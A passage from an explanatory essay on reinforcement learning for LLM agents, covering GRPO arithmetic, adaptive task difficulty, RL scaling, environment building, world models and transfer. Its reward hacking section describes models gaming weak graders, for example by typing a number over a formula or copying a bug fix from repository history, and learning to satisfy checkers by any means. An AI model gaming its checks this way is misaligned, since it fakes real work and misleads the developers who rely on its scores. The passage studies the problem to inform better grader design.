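| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column matters more than its place in the formula suggests. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for pass-or-fail rewards, the whole update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average directions of the successes and the failures. The multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split, even though a lone success has a large individual weight.

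Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never completes. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. The choice may matter little in practice. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared both versions with a third and found that all three performed about equally well.

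### Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, a group of G attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, and such a group produces no learning signal. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would have produced no signal.

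Hard tasks are affected most, because so few attempts succeed. At a 2% pass rate, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success. The chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, with 64 attempts, and to about 92% with 128. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. At 2%, that is about 50 attempts. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at firms that build training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible.

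The system in *DAPO* keeps sampling tasks until it has a full batch, discarding any task on which all the model's attempts get the same score. The model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 42% to 50% when this filter was added as the last of several changes. But the filter doesn't recover the computing spent on the discarded attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it also discards mostly the hardest and easiest tasks, so training concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty and may neglect problems at the edge of the model's ability. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of attempts by task.

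Another approach is to change the tasks as the model improves. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments that generate problems at adjustable levels of difficulty. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers by reasoning, without running code, and a higher level means a longer list. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Training starts with both the lowest level, ℓ, and the highest, h, set to 0. The software picks each new problem's level at random between them.
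2. It counts attempts and successes at level h only.
3. Once it has enough attempts, it compares their success rate with a threshold, 90% in the sorting example. If the model has reached the threshold, h goes up by one. The counts return to zero either way.
4. If the range becomes wider than a set number of levels, ℓ moves up too, so the easiest problems drop out.

For instance, with a window of four levels, a model that masters level 3 moves from levels 0–3 to levels 1–4. Each environment has its own range because level 5 in sorting is not comparable to level 5 in Sudoku.

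Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges, training a model with 7 billion parameters on sorting and on multiplication. When the range included only easy problems, the model mastered them and the share of informative groups fell to zero. With a very wide range, some groups stayed informative, but most problems were the wrong difficulty and learning was slow. When they trained models on 256 environments together, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12. No single fixed range could suit all of them, and the adaptive version beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 even though that covered every level in use. (Zeng and colleagues also report gains in environments held back from training, which bear on transfer.)

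The method needs a way to adjust a task's difficulty, and sorting has an obvious one. A workbook could have more sheets, longer chains of formulas or several errors at once, but it is not clear that each of these makes the task predictably harder for a model. Zeng and colleagues consider how to control difficulty an open problem for work without clear right answers, such as creative writing.

### How little one score teaches

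A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum only when passing and failing are equally likely. At a 2% pass rate, the average is about 0.14 bits because failure is almost certain.

The pass-or-fail reward covers the whole attempt. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote, so if the model reads ten irrelevant columns before finding and repairing the bad formula, the useless reads get the same advantage of +1.73 as the repair. The useless reads lose this undeserved credit only over many attempts, because they also appear in failed ones.

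In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a model gets per token from reinforcement learning and from pre-training. He estimates that each token of text supplies up to 16 bits at the start of pre-training and perhaps 3 by the end. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens supplies at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that an attempt runs to a million tokens. Pre-training then supplies on the order of a million times more information per token, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

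Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either source. Partial credit can raise the limit for RL, though probably by only a few usable bits. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, whereas much of the information in internet text is the exact wording of hasty comments. RL's clear success on mathematics and programming shows that a small amount of well-chosen information can improve a model a great deal. Ord guesses that the shortage of information instead limits breadth, so a model may become very good at the tasks developers chose while improving less at everything else, as DeepMind's early game-playing agents did. If he is right, this weakens the premise that practice produces general ability.

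### How far more computing can take RL

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimated that matching the gain from one generation of GPT to the next would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL computing. He started from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think 100 times as long per question raised its score on competition mathematics from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL training was about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so RL training would have to increase 10,000-fold to produce the same gain as thinking 100 times as long.

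Each GPT generation used roughly 100 times the pre-training computing of the last. Earlier studies suggest that about 1,000 times as much thinking per question gives a similar benefit. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so the estimate for the same benefit is 1,000,000 times as much RL computing.

Early increases in RL added little to the total cost of training because RL started as a tiny share of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training alone. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to spending as much on RL as on pre-training.

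Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate rests on very little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms and better environments can also steepen the curve. Khatri and colleagues' improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although they tested it at much smaller scales than o1. If the slope of RL doubled and everything else stayed the same, Ord's estimate would fall from a million to a thousand.

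Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the shape of the curve itself. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped function of computing C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A, which earlier stood for the advantage, is now the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000, so a developer can forecast the result of a large run from a smaller one.

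The ceiling depends partly on how the RL is done. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The experiments also held the model and the data constant, and used extra computing to repeat the same 53,000 or so mathematics problems. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this adds attempts rather than tasks or environments, so the flattening is weak evidence about what new environments would do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower error in pre-training reliably performed better after a given amount of RL, and that models pre-trained on more text improved faster per unit of RL. Ord's conversion estimates how much RL could replace a generation of pre-training, but these results suggest that the two work better together.

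### New abilities or more reliable ones

Since GRPO can reinforce only what the model has already produced at least once, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RL beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

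RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. Given 128 attempts at each problem, though, the base model will very probably solve both, and the trained model only one.

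Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes after many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On one test, the base model solved 25 such problems and produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the RL methods of the time changed how often a model used reasoning that the base model could already produce. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

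GRPO limits how far one update can raise the probability of any token to keep training stable, but this limit may contribute to attempts becoming too alike. *DAPO* points out that under a common 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. The system in *DAPO* relaxes the upper limit to 28% to keep attempts more varied.

Later studies have made the result look less universal. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on mathematics and most often saw the pattern that Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that one of the base models rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. They also classified the strategies in thousands of answers and found that after RL the model used an average of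 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used binary search.

Sixteen samples can't show that a strategy was new to the model, because a strategy the base model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that RL changes how often a model selects each strategy, which can widen or narrow coverage without adding new strategies. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for arithmetic, where training altered the model's final outputs but left its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

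*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RL improves small steps the model can already do, which the model then combines into solutions it could not produce before. In the earlier example of a ten-step booking, raising the agent's accuracy at each step from 50% to 95% would raise its success rate from about one in a thousand to about 60%. One could call this greater reliability or a new ability, but for an agent on a long task the difference is mostly a matter of wording.

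According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), RL sharpens skills the base model already has, but may unlock new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its competence. This fits the arithmetic of the training step, and it makes a sequence of gradually harder tasks look more promising than a fixed set. Epoch AI goes further and holds that RL has enabled models to do long software tasks that they couldn't have done before with any amount of extra thinking. The pass@k studies don't settle that claim, because they mostly test fairly small models on mathematics and short programs.

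For reading (a), about computer work, reliability may be most of what an employer wants. An agent that repairs the workbook once in a thousand attempts is useless without a perfect grader to pick out the successful one. Reading (b), about learning unfamiliar things as people do, also requires abilities beyond the range of the agent's pre-training. An agent without them would have trouble with software that its training text did not prepare it for.

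### Reward hacking

The training step uses only the score, so it makes whatever behavior earned a high score more likely, whether or not the developers wanted it.

Suppose the March workbook has the weak grader, which accepts 11,700 typed over the formula. The model repairs the formula in 2% of attempts and takes this shortcut in 10%. A group of 64 attempts would then contain about six shortcuts and one genuine repair, all with the same advantage, so the update reinforces the shortcut about five times as often. As the shortcut becomes more common, genuine repairs can disappear. Rare shortcuts can spread too. If the only passing attempt in a group of 64 is a cheat, its advantage is about +7.9. A filter that discards uniform groups would keep this group, and adaptive difficulty would respond to the rising pass rate as it would to real progress.

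Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One fairly harmless example involves programming tasks, which often use a real code repository restored to its state just before someone fixed a bug. If the builder leaves the repository's later history in place, the model can look up the fix and copy it. The code works and passes the tests, but the model has practised copying a fix instead of debugging. Interviewees said that graders take many rounds of revision to secure, and Barber and Denain note that models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year.

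Developers can reduce the risk by checking results with fixed rules instead of a second model's judgement. In *DAPO*, for example, the grader compares the final answer with the correct one. But even an exact check can reward bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read through correct answers to hard problems and found a few that the model had reached without any valid argument.

A hack may also affect behaviour on tasks unrelated to the one where the model learned it. The model uses the same parameters for all tasks, and the score does not determine whether it learns a narrow lesson from a successful hack, such as "look in the repository's history", or a broad one, such as "satisfy the checker by any means available". The broad lesson would raise scores in many environments, so training in a large collection with weak graders could favour it, through the same process that is supposed to make useful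 skills general. Safety training beforehand does not reliably prevent this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that it can increase or reduce harmful behaviour under RL, depending on how developers design the environment.

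## How work is turned into training environments, and what resists it

Office work rarely comes in the form that RL needs. A clerk handles each expense claim once, in a live system, and a manager may notice a mistake weeks later or never. To train an agent on this job, someone has to build a version of it that software can restart thousands of times and score within seconds. Doing this well is slow and fairly expensive, and nobody yet knows how to do it for some kinds of work. Reading (a), that agents will do most of the work people do on computers, depends partly on how common those kinds of work are.

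### From an expense claim to an environment

Suppose a salesperson comes back from Lisbon with six receipts, and a clerk has to enter them in the company's accounting system. The company pays at most €180 a night for hotels, and a manager must approve any claim above €1,000.

An agent can't practise this in the real accounting system. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research paper on building such environments, that every attempt would write to real accounts, nobody could reset them between attempts, and the screen doesn't show the full state of the records. Public websites also slow down or block automated visitors. Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool, according to Barber and Denain. The builder therefore writes a copy of the application and controls the database behind it. Connecting an environment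 to outside services makes it more realistic but harder to contain. In 2026, agents in training or tests reached real systems, and developers paused some training.

The copy doesn't need every feature of the original. Pandya and colleagues call a copy deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks require and each workflow leaves a record precise enough to check. The expense claim needs receipts, spending limits, permissions, an approval step and a log of changes, but the copy could leave out payroll. A booking site with many pages is still shallow by this standard if an agent can't set the number of guests.

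Next the builder fills the database. It needs many records, because in a system with one employee and one claim, the agent would have nothing to search for or mix up. The records also have to agree with one another, so that the hotel receipt matches a payment on the company card and the approving manager appears in the staff directory. For a copy of a lodging site, Pandya and colleagues used 3,700 real listings from a public dataset. They had to generate mail, banking and health records, because real ones are private.

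Some companies invent an entire employer as training material. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises an investigation by The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer created by the data company Turing. It has financial records, performance reviews, internal emails and workplace disputes. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants write such scenarios. One scenario, a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, includes more than 100 fictional documents.

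Then someone writes the task, perhaps "Enter Marta's Lisbon receipts and send the claim for approval". The task becomes harder if one hotel night cost €210 and the manager allowed the exception in an email two weeks earlier. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought knowing the job and how current models behave matters more for this step than knowing machine learning. If no model succeeds, the task might be impossible, so one founder wanted a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer.

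The grader compares the database before and after the attempt. A correct attempt adds six entries with the right amounts and leaves a claim awaiting approval, with no payment made. In Pandya and colleagues' version, a language model makes the final comparison, because an answer of $288 should match a reference of $287.62. The model is given the reference and the outcome, meaning the agent's answer or the changes in the database, but not the transcript, so an agent can't pass by describing work it didn't do. The grader also ignores changes beyond the required ones. This is reasonable if an agent stars an email while marking it as read, but it also means an agent could file Marta's claim correctly, delete a colleague's and still pass. An accounting task would therefore need a list of things that must stay the same.

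Finally, the builder looks for loopholes. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), an open collection of generated tasks, runs two automatic checks on each task. The grader must reject the untouched database, and it must accept the result of replaying a reference solution. A task that passes both checks may still have a poor grader. A grader that tested only the total of Marta's claim would pass, but it would also accept a single invented receipt for the right sum. The builder therefore also has to try wrong solutions, such as splitting the claim into two below €1,000, and then read the high-scoring attempts for signs of reward hacking.

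### What it costs, and what buyers get

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to the 18 people whom Barber and Denain consulted in early 2026. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. A copy of a simple website for an agent to operate costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy would add $1,000 per task if the builder wrote 300 tasks for it. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

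Developers also pay for the computing used in training, which Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimated at about $2,400 per task. This covers 320 attempts (groups of 64, repeated five times), each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) contrasts a few carefully engineered tasks with many generated ones, which tend to be less varied and to give weaker feedback. If Mechanize's estimate is right, buying a $200 task instead of a $2,000 one reduces the total cost from $4,400 to $2,600, but if the cheaper task is bad, the $2,400 spent on computing is wasted. The argument depends on the price of an attempt. At $1 each, 320 attempts would cost $320, and the expensive task would be much harder to justify.

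Companies spend far less on environments than on computing. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so money probably does not limit the supply of environments. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard. One researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were having a language model write the tasks.

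Another researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let a model write the copy and barely check it. The result, he said, was a large number of useless environments. Pandya and colleagues tested how much damage a poor copy can do. They trained one model on shallow copies of the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI platform Hugging Face, and another on deep copies, where early actions affected what the agent could do later. Then they tested both on the real sites:

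| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| None on these copies | 80% | 48% |
| Shallow copies | 75% | 48% |
| Deep copies | 85% | 65% |

Training on the shallow copies had not penalized bad habits such as repeating an action that does nothing. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the five-point drop on Allrecipes amounts to about two tasks and is weak evidence that shallow copies do harm. The evidence that they do little good is stronger. The 17-point gain from deep copies on Hugging Face is also more substantial, although the two sets of training examples were not perfectly matched.

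Human testers can miss bugs that affect agents. On EchoStay, Pandya and colleagues' copy of a lodging site, people could easily set the number of guests, but agents often could not. When that happened, the number silently stayed at its default, and any booking that depended on it failed. Repairing the control raised the share of those bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. If nobody had noticed the bug, training would have treated correct attempts as failures and might have taught the model to avoid a feature that works elsewhere. In EchoChat, a copy of a team messaging application, the grader no longer matched the data, and only 34% of the tasks could be graded until the builders fixed it.

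Good environments also become less useful as models improve. The chief executive of Halluminate, a nine-person start-up that builds environments for financial work, told Inc. Russia that their complexity has to double every six to eight months to remain useful for the best models. Over two years, that would mean environments eight to sixteen times as complex. He has an obvious interest in persuading customers to replace the environments they bought last year, but investors also seem to expect demand to continue. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one such investment in a company that simulates jobs for agents.

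### Environments that models build

Because skilled builders are scarce, developers have tried having models do more of the building. The easiest method is to skip building the application and have a language model invent its replies. When an agent asks to look up Marta's claim, the model makes up a plausible response. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li et al., 2025), a survey of the field, notes that this avoids programming errors and the cost of calling real services but is less realistic. The invented system may also lose a receipt that the agent entered ten steps earlier, since no database stores it. A compromise is to let agents work on a saved copy of a real database, which keeps the facts consistent.

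Prime Intellect's General Agent gives each task a real database but has a language model write everything in it. The model picks a subject, such as a day spa, defines the kinds of record, and writes the tools, a request, a reference solution and a grader. A second, weaker model attempts the task 20 times. If it succeeds at least 80% of the time, the task becomes the first of five levels. The first model makes each later level harder, for instance by adding records, a budget or spelling mistakes, and keeps a new version only if the weaker model's success rate falls into a lower band. More than 1,000 copies of the task-writing model worked in parallel for several days, with almost no supervision, and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 subjects.

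At the interviewees' price of $20,000 each, building 1,040 simple environments by hand would cost about $21 million before anyone had written a task. Many of the subjects should also count as separate environments under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because 78% of the tools appear in only one family of tasks and have their own rules. But the spa tasks all have the same basic form. The customer states everything in one message, sometimes asking the agent not to check back, and only the agent changes the database. An agent could train on a thousand such businesses and get no practice with customers who change their minds.

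In one of the hardest spa tasks, a pregnant customer asks for a massage with soft pressure. The database contains a "Prenatal Massage" with medium pressure and a "Couples Massage" with light pressure. Most failed attempts booked the prenatal massage, but the grader counted the couples massage as correct. Prime Intellect rightly treats this as a failure to read the data, but a good receptionist might hesitate to book a couples massage for one person, and would probably ask the customer. The task is checkable because it reduces a question of judgement to one field in a database, and a model that trains on many tasks like it may learn to rely on the field over common sense.

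GLM-5.1, the stronger model that wrote the tasks, had a mean success rate of 79% and a median of 98% on those at the hardest level, so it has little left to learn from the collection. But RL raised a smaller model's average reward on the collection from 30% to about 70% in 200 steps. Prime Intellect plans to make harder tasks by testing them against a stronger model. It is less clear whether a model can keep writing tasks that are both correct and difficult for itself, since it also has to write the solution and the grader.

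Echoverse covers a much narrower range, but each of its environments contains much more. Pandya and colleagues had AI agents build ten full applications, including a bank, a health-records system and a lodging site with 23 database tables. Under human supervision, some agents wrote the software, others tested it against a list of claims about what it should do, and others fixed the faults. An application could advance only when at least 95% of the claims held. The agents checked whether each task was possible by reading the application's code and database and by using its screens. This avoids the bias that comes from keeping only tasks that some model happens to solve.

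The team also noticed that models often got stuck on calendars, so they had the system generate 100 web pages in which an agent picks a date, with six kinds of calendar and various visual styles. This is an easy way to add variety where a model is weak.

They also repaired the environments after training began. A model trained on the first version of EchoStay scored 16.2%, and one trained on the repaired version scored 38.5%. The repair changed which tasks the environment could support, and each model was tested on its own version, so the scores don't show how much better the second model was at the same tasks. But they do suggest that the work of building an environment continues after training starts.

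### World models as training grounds

A world model replaces the program itself with a learned simulator that predicts what an agent will see after each action. *Between world models and model worlds* (Mitrokhov, 2024) traces the current interest in world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They trained a large neural network on what an agent sees in a car-racing game and a shooting game, then trained a small control network inside the large network's predictions, which they called a "dream".

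Google DeepMind has used this to generate worlds on request. Genie 2 made playable 3D scenes from a single image, and Google DeepMind (2024) offered it as a source of training environments for future agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, which generates a scene from a sentence and responds to movement in real time, at 24 frames per second. They called world models a key stepping stone to AGI because agents could train in an unlimited series of generated environments. In an early test, the team put SIMA, an agent for 3D settings, into generated worlds and gave it goals to reach by moving around.

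No other method offers so much breadth for so little effort, because a user can create a warehouse by typing a description instead of programming it. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter's announcement lists limitations that would rule out nearly all office work. An agent could perform only a small range of actions, text was often illegible unless the user had supplied it in the description, and a session lasted a few minutes. It was also hard to simulate several independent agents in one scene. An accounting system, for example, consists mostly of text, and its numbers must stay the same until someone changes them.

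Genie 4 followed in October 2026. The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports better physics, sound, characters who hold conversations, and scenes that stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the previous limit. According to the earlier announcement, scenes stayed broadly consistent for several minutes but visual memory lasted only about one, so the doubling probably refers to memory. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which another Google model broke a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that the robot could rehearse them before trying them in reality. Details can still drift, and rendering accurate text within a scene remains an unsolved problem.

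The lack of a reliable grader may be a bigger problem for training than the short sessions. Genie 3 doesn't represent the agent's goal and has no database to check whether the agent reached it, so a second model has to judge from the pictures. This brings back the errors that Pandya and colleagues avoided by reading the database. The simulator can also be wrong in the agent's favour. If a locked door swings open because doors in the training videos usually did, RL will reinforce pushing on locked doors. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, an opinion piece, objects that creating convincing worlds doesn't mean an AI understands the real one. A simulator used for training needs to get the consequences that matter for the task right, and a convincing picture is weak evidence that it does.

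### Work without an agreed grader

A company's expense policy determines the right decision on a claim, but writing that policy is also office work and has no right answer. A strict limit on hotels saves money but may annoy the sales staff, and managers could reasonably disagree about the trade-off even after seeing a year of results.

The same difficulty appears in programming, which looks easy to grade. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass a set of tests, but some are better designed than others. Tests can show that a program works today, but it takes judgement to tell whether another programmer will be able to extend it next year. A model trained only on the tests is not rewarded for making the program easier to extend.

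Builders can grade part of such work by breaking it into smaller pieces. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes 88 problems on checking a company before an acquisition. Finance professionals wrote them from anonymised real deals. Fixed checks and AI graders score the results, but they don't assess whether the company was worth buying. In one problem, the agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, during which the terms of the deal change. A grader can check whether the agent followed the latest instruction and left the other clauses alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the whole set, so models still have plenty to learn from problems graded this way.

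Huang and colleagues found that most methods for adjusting tasks to an agent's ability depend on results that software can verify, or on people who check the tasks. They also report that scoring each step of an attempt helps less in creative writing than in logical work such as coding, and that the models used for this tend to score too high. An AI company can still use a rubric to train an agent on open-ended work, but the agent learns to satisfy the rubric. How useful that is depends on how well the experts who wrote the rubric agree with each other and with the eventual customers.

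### Projects that last for months

An environment for month-long work need not run for a month, which a reader of Redwood Research's blog worried could make training astronomically expensive. An agent types faster than a person, and a simulated colleague can reply at once. The cost of computing is harder to avoid. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* offers a guess of a million tokens for about an hour and a half of human work. If token use grew in proportion to working time, a month of 160 working hours would take about 107 million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $1,600, and the 320 attempts behind Mechanize's estimate would cost about $500,000 for one task.

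That is a rough figure, and cheaper models would lower it, but it explains why developers would rather divide a project into stages. An agent could start from a saved copy of a half-finished project and work on the next stage for an hour, with a grader at the end. This removes some of the difficulty of long projects. A person who chooses a bad structure in the first week has to work with it in the fourth, but an agent that trains on separate stages always starts from someone else's choices and never has to deal with the later effects of its own. Tasks in Echoverse often take five to thirty actions, and Halluminate's take hundreds of steps, still far fewer than a month-long project would.

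A simulation of a month's work also has to include the events that would have happened during that month. If the job is to run an advertising campaign, the environment needs customers who respond to it. A builder could write rules for their behaviour, but the agent would then learn to advertise to customers who follow those rules, not to real ones.

### Dealings with people

Barber and Denain found growing interest in training on conversations with several turns, and language models can play the customers and colleagues in them. This makes practice easier to provide, but the simulated people still behave like language models. They probably answer more promptly and reveal more than a real manager would, and they have no career to protect. An agent that learns to win them over has learned what persuades a language model, which may not persuade a person.

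Documents can convey some of the social complexity instead. Cirrus Sleep includes disputes between employees, and Halluminate's contract problem includes clients who change their instructions. The agent can read about the disputes and draw conclusions, but they are finished records, so nothing it writes will calm anyone down or make a dispute worse.

Another gap is that most environments pause between an agent's observation and its next action, as Huang and colleagues point out. In a real office, the manager may withdraw the exception for Marta's hotel while the clerk is entering it. Some recent environments therefore keep running while the agent works, so messages can arrive in the middle of a task. This seems like an ordinary engineering problem, and developers will probably solve it well before they can simulate a colleague who remembers being let down six months ago.

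### Physical action and the argument from embodiment

Physical work is the largest area that digital tasks leave out. Robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. One start-up offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could record its cleaners at work. Robots sold to customers could collect their own data, but developers first need data to make robots useful enough to sell.

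Simulation helps with some skills. The robotics company Figure taught its humanoid robot to walk by training a virtual copy in a physics simulator. For walking, a developer mostly has to simulate the robot's body and the ground. To train a robot to tidy kitchens, the developer would need realistic simulations of drawers, sponges and spilled milk that cover the variety found in real kitchens.

Some people conclude that an AI without a body can't be generally intelligent. Part of their case is economic, since farming, construction and most other industries older than the internet involve moving things. The more interesting part is about learning. A surfer learns from how her own body responds to a wave. Descriptions and videos of other people couldn't teach her this, because they don't show what her own mistakes would have led to. Young children learn a good deal about objects before they can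 talk, by dropping and pushing them. This experimenting may be why people can later learn so much from a few examples. If so, an agent that has only clicked and typed would lack the foundation for learning unfamiliar things as people do, which is reading (b).

The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to the language model itself. He holds that a system trained to predict words doesn't acquire the common-sense understanding of the physical world that people and animals rely on, and so can't plan as they do. In 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he proposed a different design. Mitrokhov summarises it as centred on a hierarchy of world models, which is meant to capture that common sense, with the agent choosing actions that minimise a predicted cost. On this view, a system may not strictly need a body, because it could learn to predict the world from video, but ten thousand more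 spreadsheet tasks wouldn't help.

Researchers disagree about whether language models already contain something like a world model. Mitrokhov cites studies in which they show little grasp of geometry or cause and effect, and others that treat large generative models as good enough to simulate driving. Those studies date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. Language models have gone much further without bodies than many believers in embodiment expected. This counts against the strong claim that useful intelligence is impossible without a body, but it doesn't show that models can learn from screen work what children learn from dropping things.

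Simulators are a partial answer. In Eastern Eye's *Google unveils ‘Genie 3’ world model to train AI robots*, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey describes world models as a way for disembodied AI to explore and interact with environments. A future agent might train partly in simulated kitchens and partly in simulated offices. But it would learn accurate physics only where the simulator is accurate, and developers would need real robots to find out where that is.

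The other reply is that the goal may not include physical work. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without doing any. On that definition, the lack of a body matters only if it makes an agent worse at desk work, such as planning a warehouse it has never walked through. OpenAI's 2018 definition is harder to meet without physical work. Under reading (c), digital agents might do the research that produces capable robots, but some of the experiments would still have to take place in the physical world, where the robots' speed and breakdowns would limit the pace.

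## Whether skills carry over to unfamiliar environments

An environment is far more useful to a developer if training in it also improves an agent's performance in other environments. To test this, researchers measure a model in several environments, train it in some of them, and then measure it again in the rest. Transfer is the change in scores in the environments not used for training. The argument for general agents depends on transfer being substantial and growing as developers add environments.

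Test results are more informative when the held-back environments differ more from those used in training. For an agent trained on a workbook of March expenses, charting travel costs in that workbook would be a new task in a familiar environment. An accounting system would have different rules, but the agent would still find records, forms and error messages in plain English. A program with unlabelled buttons and no stated purpose would offer almost nothing familiar.

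### Early tests in games

Researchers tested game-playing agents this way before language agents existed. OpenAI's Procgen (2020) is a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, so developers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents tended to memorise small sets of levels, and in some games they had to train on thousands before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones. But a new level is only a new task, not a new environment, because the game's rules stay the same.

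DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the goals and terrain across hundreds of thousands of games in a simulated 3D world. Its agents made progress in games held back from training, such as hide-and-seek, and often experimented until something worked. But every game used the same physics and controls, so XLand could not show whether an agent would cope with a different kind of software.

### Practice in one environment

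Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this on language agents in environments that differed in the knowledge they required and in their observations and actions. They used GRPO to train two open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Two of the five environments were the online shop WebShop and the text-based household game ALFWorld. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it gathers ingredients and crafts Minecraft items through typed commands. In BabyAI, it follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball" in a simple grid world.

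Skills carried over well to new tasks in the same environment. Training only on easier tasks raised the 7B model's score on the harder half of WebShop's test tasks from 17.4% to 77.5%, and the 3B model's score on ALFWorld's harder tasks from 8% to 82%. On SearchQA, the 7B model's score on harder questions rose less, from 10.4% to 21.1%.

The picture changed when the environment changed. Training in one environment raised a model's score there by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 points for the 7B model. In the other four environments, the average gain was only about 3 points for either model. The results for the 7B model, in points gained or lost, were:

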